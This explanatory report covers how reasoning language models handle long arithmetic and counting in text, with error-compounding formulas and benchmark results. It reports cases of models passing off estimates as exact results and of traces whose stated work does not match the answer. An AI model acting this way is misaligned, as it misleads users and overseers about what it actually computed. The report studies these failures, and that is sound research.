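# Manual computation and complexity avoidance in reasoning models

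## How a reasoning model calculates in text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking alongside them. These models did well on competition mathematics and programming, but failed at tasks that people find easy, if dull, such as counting the words in a long paragraph or listing the moves of a puzzle with a known solution.

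Manual computation tasks consist of many simple steps. A reasoning model often works through them line by line in text, so larger tasks require more text, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong. Sometimes the model stops partway and assumes or guesses the rest. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to the model's architecture, the build-up of small errors, its training, or experiments that gave it no calculation tools.

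### Tokens, traces and interpreters

Language models read and write tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of a word. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) note in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* that two to four consecutive letters often form a single token, so a model receives "strawberry" as a few chunks rather than ten letters. A model writes one token at a time, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. This report measures how much work a calculation takes by its number of tokens.

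A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. DeepSeek-R1 shows this text to the user, which allowed Marjanović and Patel (2025) to study it at length in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. OpenAI hides it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, the programming interface does not display reasoning tokens, but they still take up room in the context window (the text a model can work with at once) and the customer still pays for them. Traces are also limited as evidence because they may not show how the model produced the answer, and some providers release only a paraphrase of the hidden text, as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) points out.

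A reasoning model usually has a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens it may generate for a problem. Either the developer or the experimenter sets it. OpenAI advises customers to leave room for the reasoning as well as the visible answer. If a calculation exceeds the budget, the model gives no answer, even if its method was sound.

A code interpreter is a tool that runs a program the model has written and returns the output. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter* describes Python code running in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. If the program crashes, the model can rewrite it and try again. The interpreter is separate from the model, so a developer has to add it to the request. OpenAI's sample request also includes an instruction to write and run code for every mathematics question. Without the tool, a model can still write a working program but cannot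 run it.

### Text as working memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send their input through a fixed stack of layers once to produce each token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats this pass as a circuit of constant depth, which a longer input makes wider but not deeper. The model can add depth only by writing a token, adding it to the input, and running the stack again.

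Counting to n one item at a time requires passing through every smaller number, and each value depends on the one before. The number of sequential operations therefore grows with n, while the number of layers is fixed. Zhang, Cao and You describe how the model gets around this by writing the current value of the counter as tokens, reading those tokens back in on the next pass, and adding one. The written number serves the same purpose as the internal memory in older recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from each input to the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this role of the text "working memory".

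*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows formally that a network's depth limits how many serial computations it can do without written steps, and that writing T steps raises the limit to T. T has to be large. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain growing only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one growing in proportion to the input length adds more on sequential problems. A model is therefore unlikely to fit a thousand dependent steps of a sequential problem into ten lines.

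Counting and adding, however, are not provably sequential. Theorists let their model circuits contain majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on, and He and colleagues note that such a gate makes it possible to count within a single layer. Adding up a list is also a constant-depth problem. Zhang and colleagues concede that a transformer's weights could be set by hand to make it count in parallel, but they report that ordinary training does not produce those weights. In small transformers trained by Li and colleagues, one layer was enough to learn whether a string of bits has an even or odd sum, but composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit needed either a very deep network or written steps.

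Some problems provably require a model to write out intermediate steps, at least under standard conjectures, while for others the need has been observed in trained models. Addition is a fairly stark example of the second kind. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the matching numbers. It measured the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. When models had to answer directly, none of the four larger ones tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got past six numbers. With a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The totals have surely changed since 2025, but the gap between six and 2,176 is hard to explain by anything except the writing.

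Writing out steps improved models' accuracy before reasoning models existed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an early "scratchpad" experiment in which it raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. He et al. tested the reverse on open reasoning models by deleting the finished trace before the model answered. Accuracy on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This drop slightly overstates the benefit of the working itself, because a finished trace often states the answer outright and the model only has to copy it.

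### Manual computation and complexity avoidance

Suppose a user pastes in forty prices and asks for the exact total.

*Manual computation* is counting, arithmetic, sorting or simulation that a model does step by step in text, without running a program. To add forty prices, for example, the model writes $4.35, adds $12.80 to get $17.15, adds $7.15 to get $24.30, and continues to the fortieth price, which gives the correct total if every addition is right.

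*Complexity avoidance* is when a model drops a correct but long method for an unjustified assumption, a guess or an abbreviated answer. Here the model correctly adds the first eight of the forty prices and gets $58.40. It then writes that the others look similar, multiplies the average of $7.30 by forty and returns $292.00 as the exact total.

The definition includes the word "unjustified" because some shortcuts are reasonable. If the user had asked for a rough figure, $292 would have been a sensible reply. If twenty of the prices were $5 and twenty were $7, two multiplications would give the exact total, and the shortcut would be justified. The invented case is a failure because the model abandoned a method that would have worked and presented an estimate as a calculated result. The behaviour would be the same even if the estimate happened to be right.

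A wrong total is not enough to distinguish the two behaviours, because a model that added all forty prices but dropped a ten-cent carry at number 31 would also return one. Only the trace separates that slip from the extrapolation, subject to the caveat about traces already given. One behaviour can also lead into the other, as it does here, where the model does eight additions and then guesses.

No published paper seems to use "manual computation" and "complexity avoidance" as a pair. They are descriptive labels for behaviors that researchers report under various names. The closest match is *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which lists "accumulation of errors" and "statistical shortcuts and educated guesses" as separate causes of failure. *Empirical Computation* (2025) names only the first behavior, using its title phrase for getting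 a result by prompting a model where one would normally run a program. For the second, *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, describes a preference for heuristics over direct computation. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) has a failure category called "Evasion/Forfeit" and describes a model that called a geometry problem computationally infeasible and returned an empty solution. These categories overlap only partly, so a percentage from one paper does not transfer to another.

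### How small errors compound

Let a calculation have n steps, and let each step go wrong with probability e, the per-step error rate, regardless of what happened at the other steps. One step succeeds with probability 1 − e. Two in a row succeed with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). All n succeed with probability

(1 − e)^n

which is never more than exp(−en), as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows in its derivation. Take e = 0.001 and n = 1,000. Then 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37, and a model that gets 999 steps in every thousand right fails on nearly two thirds of the problems. For the forty prices, with one addition counted per price, the same error rate gives 0.96. At 5,000 steps it gives less than 0.01.

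Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the length at which a task's success rate drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e). With an error rate of e = 0.001 and s = 0.5, that is about 693 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the length to about 1,386. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply as problem size (the parameter that adds steps without changing the method) increases, even when the model follows the right method throughout and its error rate stays tiny and constant.

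The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, that every step must be right for the answer to be right, and that errors are never corrected. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and the deviations can make the formula's estimate either too high or too low.

Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rises as a task goes on. To find out why, they planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the model did on later turns, an effect they call self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models did not show it when they wrote a reasoning trace, so this cause may matter less for reasoning models. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays almost perfect for short sequences, then drops to zero around a characteristic length,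 faster than the exponential decay that independent errors would produce.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, reject the simple formula because it fits their data poorly, and propose another. In their account, the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens matter, is slightly off on every token. When the tokens come from a small set, such as digits, these errors are correlated and accumulate over the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. They treat the worst error in a run as a random vector with q components, where q is the small number of plausible wrong directions. The vector's typical size grows in proportion to the task's length. Accuracy is the probability that its size stays below the threshold, and a second parameter, r, sets the noise per token. The formula predicts that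 accuracy stays near 1 at first and then declines as tasks get longer. In tests on eight tasks with three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) and about 200,000 prompts, it fit well in most cases and failed completely in one.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error in a text, and that the context all but determines the others. If each token carried a 1% risk, a text of 100 tokens would be free of errors only 37% of the time, yet models write coherent documents of many pages. The explanation seems right for prose, but it applies much less to a column of figures, where almost every digit is a key token.

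Self-correction affects the chance of success more than any of the factors above. If the model checks each step and repairs a fraction c of its errors, the effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − c), and the chance of completing n steps with no remaining errors becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n. With e = 0.001, n = 1,000 and c = 0.9, checking raises that chance from 0.37 to about 0.90. But checking can also introduce errors. If it replaces a correct step with a wrong one with probability f, the effective error rate is e(1 − c) + f(1 − e). With f = 0.001, the chance of success is about 0.33, slightly worse than with no checking, and the model has used extra tokens.

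*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) says that models trained by reinforcement learning typically catch arithmetic errors in loops that begin with "Wait". Sinha and colleagues got mixed results when they instructed models to re-check their running sum at every turn. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking made them run out of context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and some of their re-calculations contained new arithmetic errors. Checking is itself manual computation, with its own error rate, and it adds tokens to simple work that already uses many. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), one model held to a constrained budget still used about 1,000 tokens on average for such work.

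### With and without an interpreter

Raju and Netrapalli remark that tasks of this kind have no direct practical interest, since a language model can easily write code to solve them. That holds when the model can run the code, but in many of the best-known experiments it could not. A model can produce the same written calculations in three situations, which call for different conclusions.

Without an interpreter, a model can only get an exact answer by calculating in text, so doing this doesn't show that it prefers to calculate by hand. Such an experiment can measure how accurate the hand calculation is, how many tokens it uses, and at what length the model gives up. Giving up may still be complexity avoidance, because the model could have continued the calculation. But if the full calculation would not fit in the token budget, it is unclear whether the model is avoiding complexity, since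 an abbreviated answer may be the best one available.

Manual computation is evidence of a model's tendencies only when the model was offered an interpreter and didn't use it, because it then had an alternative. The wording of the request still matters, since a model explicitly told to use the tool is in a different position from one given no guidance. For a task as small as adding forty short prices, working by hand may be reasonable.

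A model can run a program in an interpreter and still get a wrong answer or waste work. If the prompt lists forty prices, the model might copy only thirty-nine into the code, so the program returns the wrong total. Or it might get the right total and then redo the addition in text. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but when the data are in the prompt, the model still has to copy them into the code token by token. This is a long, repetitive task, and the model can make an error at each step.

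## Multiplying, adding and sorting numbers without a calculator

Language models stop being able to multiply numbers without writing out steps at around four digits. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but even frontier models (the most capable of their time) cannot solve five-digit ones this way.

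### One product by the schoolbook method

To multiply 4,827 by 3,915 by hand, multiply 4,827 by each digit of 3,915, shift each result to its place, and add the four rows:

- 4,827 × 5 = 24,135
- 4,827 × 10 = 48,270
- 4,827 × 900 = 4,344,300
- 4,827 × 3,000 = 14,481,000
- Total: 18,897,705

Each of the four rows takes four products of single digits, for a total of sixteen. In the row for 9, 7 × 9 is 63, so write 3 and carry 6. Then 2 × 9 is 18, plus 6 is 24, so write 4 and carry 2. Then 8 × 9 is 72, plus 2 is 74, so write 4 and carry 7. Last, 4 × 9 is 36, plus 7 is 43, so the row is 43,443 before the shift. The rows for 9 and 5 have three carries each, the row for 3 has two, and the row for 1 has none. Summing the rows takes three more carries, for a total of eleven.

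If a model forgets to add the 6, the row becomes 43,383, and after the shift the total drops by 6,000 to 18,891,705. Seven of the eight digits are still right and the answer is only 0.03% too low, which is close enough for an estimate but not for an exact product. If the model instead forgets only the first carry in the row for 5, it gets 18,897,675, which has two wrong digits.

As numbers get longer, the steps needed to multiply them grow faster than the steps needed to add them. Adding two n-digit numbers takes n column sums, each with at most one carry. Multiplying them takes n² digit products, plus the work of adding the rows. Going from four digits to fifteen raises the column sums from 4 to 15 and the digit products from 16 to 225. If one digit product in a thousand were wrong, all 16 would be right 98% of the time, but all 225 only 80% of the time.

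The work of summing or sorting a list depends more on the number of items than on the number of digits. Summing 8 numbers takes 7 additions, and summing 64 takes 63. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 17 comparisons for 8 numbers and 321 for 64. The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of additions, but each comparison is easy because it usually ends at the first digit that differs and never produces a carry.

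### What a single calculation costs

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and token use on nine kinds of calculation. Three involve comparing numbers: finding the smallest or largest in a list, choosing the interval that contains a number, and sorting. Three are single operations: addition or subtraction, multiplication, and division. The last three need several operations each: exponentiation, the mean, and the standard deviation. Lists had two to five entries. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to just under 10¹⁵, so the addition problems include sums much harder than everyday ones.

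The eight models, all from 2025, were GPT-5, GPT OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each was given 500 problems per task. Five ran twice, once with as much reasoning as possible and once with little or none.

The prompt forbade calculators and code and told the models to output only the answer. A model with reasoning switched off therefore had to produce the result almost immediately, typically in about 20 tokens, while a reasoning model could still write out steps in its trace. The gap between the two runs shows how much the written working helps, but not whether the models prefer to work by hand. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the proprietary models used tools internally, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

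They scored answers in two ways. One is exact match on the first 15 significant digits. The other, log-sMAPE, gives partial credit. For a correct answer y and a model's answer ŷ, it first takes the relative error

sMAPE = |ŷ − y| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

and then computes −log₁₀(sMAPE) / 15, capped at 1. (A tiny added constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero.) The result is roughly the share of 15 significant digits that are right before the first error. The dropped 6 in the multiplication above gives a relative error of about 0.00016 and a score of 0.25. By exact match, it scores zero.

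The table gives the lowest and highest exact-match scores among the models, and the average number of tokens they used per problem when they reasoned at length.

| Operation | Correct with little or no reasoning (%) | Correct with maximal reasoning (%) | Tokens with maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 2–5 numbers | 95.6–100 | 99.0–100 | 193–1,248 |
| Addition and subtraction | 50.0–82.2 | 84.0–98.4 | 708–5,515 |
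| Mean | 33.2–55.8 | 63.4–73.8 | 446–4,821 |
| Multiplication | 13.6–23.2 | 27.8–97.8 | 1,820–13,698 |
| Division | 6.6–21.8 | 31.6–91.4 | 3,133–16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2–4.4 | 7.0–34.4 | 2,056–19,709 |
| Exponentiation | 2.2–3.4 | 5.6–46.8 | 2,815–28,086 |

Sorting is close to solved, at least for lists this short. Kreitner and colleagues also say that models do excellently on addition and means with or without reasoning, which is fair for approximate addition but too generous for the rest. Without reasoning, the models score between 79 and nearly 100 on addition by log-sMAPE (on a scale of 0 to 100), but Llama 4 Maverick gets only half of the sums exactly right. On means, no model without reasoning gets more than 56% exactly right.

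Their statement that a single calculation takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens is also too broad. It holds for multiplication, division, standard deviation and exponentiation in five of the six models that reasoned at length. Addition mostly took 3,000 to 5,500 tokens, and sorting never averaged more than 1,248. GPT OSS 120B averaged at most 3,133 tokens on any task.

Using more tokens did not reliably improve accuracy, either. GPT OSS 120B got 87.2% of multiplications right with 1,820 tokens each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.8% right with 13,698. GPT-5 was the most accurate at 97.8% and used 8,749. A single pass through the schoolbook method should take far fewer tokens than GPT-5 used. At ten tokens per digit product, even a 15-digit multiplication would need only 2,250 tokens for its products. GPT-5's trace is hidden, but it probably used a good part of its tokens to check or redo the work.

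The bottom two rows are harder to interpret. A root or a standard deviation usually has endless decimals, and the model has to get 15 digits right. "The std" of a list, as the prompt put it, is also ambiguous, because dividing by the number of entries and dividing by one less are both common conventions. The answer key used the first, so some of the failures may be disagreements about the definition. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 20,149 tokens on exponentiation with a budget of 24,576, so it may well have run out on some problems.

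### Summing and sorting longer lists

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* used longer lists of easier numbers, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. It tested 53 models on 14 tasks, including sorting, sums, medians and counting the odd or even entries. Average accuracy across all models was 81.2% for finding the largest or smallest number, 77.9% for counting odd or even entries, 72.3% for the group of tasks that includes sorting and sums, and 64.7% for means, medians and modes. These scores pool the four list lengths, so they don't show how quickly accuracy falls as lists grow from 8 to 64 numbers.

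The averages also include models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), so they are a poor guide to how the best models perform. GPT-5 averaged 84% across the tasks at its minimal reasoning setting, 96% at low, and 97% at both medium and high, so nearly all of the improvement came from the step between minimal and low.

The benchmark's best-known comparison is between Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long traces. Phi-4 got 78.92% of problems right with an average of 379 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning got 72.23% right with 6,066, about sixteen times as many.

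In one example, the models were asked to add 45, 78, 23, 91, 67, 34, 89 and 12. Phi-4 kept a running total and reached 439 in 272 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning also reached 439 but used 4,837 tokens, because it split each addition into tens and units to check it, repeated the whole chain, and then added the numbers a third time in different pairs. On 846 ÷ 18, Phi-4-reasoning did the long division correctly, then confirmed the answer, 47, by multiplication, by prime factors and by a rough estimate. That took 1,456 tokens, while Phi-4 used 47 tokens. The gap was smaller for sorting eight numbers, at 312 tokens against 89, and some of the extra text was useful because Phi-4-reasoning separated the negative numbers from the positive ones and sorted each group.

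These examples are best taken as illustrations, because the benchmark gives the same pair of token counts, 47 and 1,456, for a different division, 984 ÷ 24, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Its scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash also differ widely, from 55% in the main results to 92% or 93% in the tests of reasoning budgets. The model followed the required answer format only 63% of the time in the main results, so the lower score may partly reflect answers that the grading software could not read.

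The Phi-4 pair suggests that training a model to reason at length makes it worse at arithmetic, but the smaller Phi-4-mini improved from about 55% to 70%, using roughly eleven times as many tokens. The benchmark's third comparison, between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, also shows a large gain, though those models are from different generations and differ in more than their reasoning training. Token use rose sharply in all three comparisons.

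Much of that token use is repetition. In about 5,000 responses labelled by hand for the benchmark, 41% of Phi-4-reasoning's long traces were classed as mainly redundant checking and 16% as mainly helpful. Asking for an answer in "minimal tokens" cut the average from 6,066 tokens to 2,235, but that was still about six times Phi-4's normal use, and accuracy slipped to 68.34%.

A hard limit of 1,024 tokens was much worse. Phi-4-reasoning fell to 53.48%, and Qwen3-14B fell from 86.52% to 35.18%. Many of these failures may have occurred because the limit cut off the trace, not because the model made an arithmetic error.

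### How often the arithmetic goes wrong

How often reasoning models make arithmetic errors depends on the model, the operation and the size of the numbers, and the available figures vary widely.

The best-documented case dates from early 2025, when Marjanović and Patel gave DeepSeek-R1 40 pairs of numbers to multiply at each size, with six attempts per pair and up to 32,000 tokens for each attempt. It always succeeded up to six digits by six, had mixed results from seven to eleven digits, and almost always failed above twelve by twelve.

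A small, constant error rate cannot explain such a steep fall, so something else must get worse as the numbers grow. Six-digit multiplication takes 36 digit products and thirteen-digit multiplication takes 169. If the model got 99% of the six-digit problems right, the compounding formula would predict about 95% at thirteen digits, but DeepSeek-R1 scored far lower. In the middle range, accuracy rose with the length of the trace, peaked, and then dropped considerably for the longest traces. Marjanović and Patel suggest that in the longest traces the model may follow a wrong approach until it gives up, or may find the right answer, wrongly judge it to be a mistake, and replace it. Giving up on a workable method would be complexity avoidance, but they offer this as a hypothesis and did not count how often it happened.

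Results from 2026 show the same dependence on size. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplication up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four digits, and every model failed at fifteen. The models could still add large numbers. The multiplication results seem at odds with GPT-5's 97.8% in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, but that score averages over short and long numbers and requires only the first 15 significant digits, whereas a full product of two fifteen-digit numbers has 29 or 30. GPT-5 was also reasoning at its highest setting. Even so, its score is strong evidence that a model can do long multiplication by hand if it can use thousands of tokens.

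Small models can fail much earlier. *Close enough?* (2026) reports 26.5% accuracy on three-digit by three-digit products in its tests of small open models. On easier products, 94% of the wrong tens digits were still correctly odd or even, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The dropped carry in the worked example also happens to keep the digit odd, turning a 7 into a 1. Gemma, another small model, did not show this pattern, so the pattern is not a general feature of how models multiply.

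Addition is more reliable, but models still make mistakes with long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models to add two numbers and found that most made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, even though it accepted a response if any number in it was correct. Carrying errors and misaligned columns accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. These are mistakes in carrying out a method, like the dropped 6.

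Small models often get arithmetic wrong, and so do larger ones when they multiply or divide without writing out the steps or work with very long numbers. Models can usually sort a handful of numbers correctly, and a strong reasoning model gets most operations on short numbers right. The flagship models of late 2026 are stronger than most of those tested here and can probably do harder arithmetic correctly.

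### One token for each number

Kreitner and colleagues attribute part of the effort of arithmetic to how models read numbers. Most of the models they tested split a long number into groups of up to three digits, and the two Gemini models split it into single digits. Either way, a long number takes several tokens, and the model has to write its answer piece by piece from the left, while carries move from right to left. They propose giving every number a single token and letting the network calculate with it internally, without a written trace.

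Earlier attempts ran into trouble. xVal multiplies one learned token by the number's value, but the values have to fit between −5 and 5, which leaves little room for precision. FoNE turns a number x into a set of angles, one for each decimal place, and stores their sines and cosines. Adding two numbers then only requires adding their angles:

F(x₁ + x₂) = F(x₁) ⊙ F(x₂)

where F(x) is the encoding written as complex numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplication has no such shortcut. Each digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits, as in the sixteen products above, so the network must first recover the digits, then multiply and carry, and finally turn the result back into angles.

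Kreitner and colleagues' own method, BitTokens, uses the 64-bit format in which ordinary computers store decimal numbers. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold a power of two and 52 hold the remaining digits in binary. For example, 4,827 is about 1.1785 × 2¹² and 3,915 is about 1.9116 × 2¹¹. Multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 23 and multiplying the other parts to get about 2.2528. Halving that to bring it below 2 raises the exponent to 24, which gives about 1.1264 × 2²⁴, or 18,897,705 at full precision. The network receives each bit as a separate input, along with the bits of the number's reciprocal to help with division, and predicts all the bits of the answer at once.

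The models were small (117 million parameters) and were trained from scratch on 30 million examples of each task. When one model was trained on the comparison tasks, single arithmetic operations and ordinary text together, it used BitTokens to get 97.7% of additions, 97.8% of multiplications and 98.2% of divisions exactly right. With single-digit tokens, the same network got 96.2%, 78.4% and 51.4%. Each answer took about two output tokens with BitTokens and 15 to 18 with single-digit tokens.

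These results show that a network can learn to multiply long numbers in one step when it gets a suitable encoding and extensive training. The training also had to move from easy problems to hard ones. Without that schedule, the multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385 on the log-sMAPE scale. Kreitner and colleagues tested the method only on these small models, so nobody has yet shown that it shortens the traces of a large reasoning model.

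BitTokens also did poorly on calculations with several stages. In models trained on one task at a time, it scored 0.534 on calculating means, while ordinary three-digit tokens scored 0.976. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the model getting one pass through the network for each token of the answer, so a single-token answer gets only one pass.

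## Counting items in strings, lists and long texts

Counting is simpler than any of the arithmetic in the last section because each step only adds one, but models still lose count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting copies of a single letter, and the typical model stopped getting the number right at about 50 copies.

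### Strings of identical items

Dai and Fan asked the model how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and instructed it to return one whole number with no explanation. They began with one item, added one at a time, and asked once at each length. They turned off all tools and counted only the exact number as correct.

They measure each model's counting capacity, the sequence length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. The length at which a model first miscounts would be a poor measure, because the first mistake is usually isolated. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model counted correctly at some length beyond its first mistake. A model tested with reasoning on and off counts as two measurements.

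To find the capacity, they try every possible cut between short and long sequences. Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of questions below and above the cut, c₁ and c₂ the number of correct answers, and p₁ = c₁/n₁ and p₂ = c₂/n₂ the success rates. The first rate has to be above one half and the second below it. Each cut then gets a score:

c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

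This score is the logarithm of the probability of the observed right and wrong answers, given those two rates. The cut with the highest score marks the capacity.

Suppose a hypothetical model counts correctly at every length from 1 to 20 except 18, and incorrectly from 21 to 26. A cut after 17, just before the first mistake, scores −4.77. A cut after 20 scores higher, at −3.97, so the capacity is 20 and the error at 18 counts as a slip. A single success rate for all 26 lengths scores −15.1. The method assigns a capacity only if the best cut beats that score by more than ln 26, about 3.3, and here the margin is about 11.

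The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Newer models do not always count further. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four) to 56 for those released in 2026, while their context windows grew about 80-fold. In the Opus line, capacity with reasoning on fell from 622 for Opus 4.6 to 109 for Opus 4.8.

Accuracy also falls much more abruptly than it would if errors were independent. Under the compounding formula, a model that is right half the time at 100 items would fall to 80% accuracy at 32 items and to 20% at 232. GPT-5, whose capacity is 101, went from 80% to 20% between 98 and 107 items in five pooled scans. In the median model that Dai and Fan rescanned, the drop spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity. This is closer to the threshold that Raju and Netrapalli propose, where small errors do no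 harm until their total becomes too large.

Past the limit, the wrong answers follow patterns. Some are round numbers that the model returns whatever the true count is, and others are off by exactly 100. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit, and it made the same mistake when it had to write the answer in words. When the prompt asked only for the last digit of the count, which an error of 100 doesn't change, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths up to 479.

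The format of the string also affects how many items a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats, the choice of model accounted for about 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), so the ranking of models is fairly stable even though their capacities change with the format. Two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so a small gap between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

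### What extra reasoning adds

For 77 models, Dai and Fan compared the same weights with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, and the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Although the median change was zero, reasoning made a large difference for some models. Half of the models changed by between −3 and +7 items, but capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. DeepSeek's models gained the most. DeepSeek-V3.2 could count only 12 items without reasoning and at least 70 with it.

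Some reasoning runs also hit the limit of 8,192 tokens before they began to miscount. Dai and Fan repeated the sixteen affected runs with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the median change across all 77 models rose from zero to one item. Ten of the sixteen still gave only a lower bound. Eight models used up the larger limit on strings of only 40 to 100 letters, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why they ran out.

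One explanation is that when the items are identical, a model cannot use a note of its count to find its place in the string. Suppose a model has counted 30 letters in a string of a's and writes "30 so far". It then has to find the thirty-first "a", which looks exactly like the thirtieth and the thirty-second. With a list of names, it could write "30: Peter" and then look for the name after Peter. The running total is easy to write down in both cases, but only the note with the name shows where the model stopped.

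Three other long, sequential tasks support this because their items are distinct. In the first, the model follows a chain of statements, each linking one word to another. In the second, it applies a list of numbered changes to a running total, and in the third, it tracks the state of a four-state machine. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count of identical letters at 89, followed chains of about 300 links and kept the running total correct through all 320 steps tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, tracked the machine through 320 changes with 97% accuracy.

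A copying test is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the string of letters into a tool call, without counting. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 letters exactly, five times its counting capacity. To do that, it must have somehow kept its place among identical letters, and if it could number them as it copied, it would have the count. Dai and Fan reply that copying lets the model check itself against the source at every token. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why adding numbers to the copy should make the method fail.

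Copying also failed on long strings. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied strings of up to 420 letters exactly but dropped 50 to 200 letters from longer ones. Claude Sonnet 5 added up to 475 letters to strings longer than it could copy exactly. A model that miscopies a string into a program would therefore get a wrong count even if the code is correct.

### What the traces contain

Dai and Fan also retrieved 1,728 reasoning traces from the counting runs. They classified all 697 that ended in a wrong answer, and 305 correct ones at lengths near or above the model's capacity. They used a language model to help classify the traces under fixed rules.

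In 434 of the 697 wrong traces, the visible work did not lead to the answer. Such a trace might describe a method without applying it, break off early, or contradict the number that followed. The table breaks down the wrong traces.

| Group | What happens in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unconnected to the work | Names a number before counting, then confirms it | 57 |
| | Describes a method but does no counting | 47 |
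| Counts its own text | Counts a copy that has drifted from the original | 26 |
| | Runs on past the end of the string | 96 |
| | Stops at a round number | 125 |
| Slips in a real count | Gets the size of the last group wrong | 95 |
| | Uses a valid formula with a number it never measured | 56 |
| No final decision or answer | Repeats its checks until the tokens run out | 140 |
| | Finds a number but never returns it as the answer | 55 |

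In the largest group (247 traces), the model writes out the letters or a numbered list and then reports where its own list ended. In one trace, the model counted to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the actual string. In the "valid formula" cases, the model correctly reasons that the number of items is the number of commas plus one, but it guesses the number of commas.

Some of these failures are manual computation with an error, such as a miscounted last group. Others are closer to complexity avoidance, with traces that start from a ready-made number, describe a method without using it, or put a guess into a formula. There are 160 of these, or 23% of the wrong traces. This figure is rough because a paraphrased trace can leave out counting that the model did.

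One trace shows how hard it is to judge a shortcut from the text. A model with a capacity of 132 had to count 198 letters. It stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it had no precise way to check, and then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. The text reads like complexity avoidance, but the model is unlikely to have reached exactly 198 by luck. The network probably had the count in its internal state, so it may not have got the answer from the written tally.

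Nor was this the only such case. Of 80 correct answers above capacity, 30 came with no completed count in the trace.

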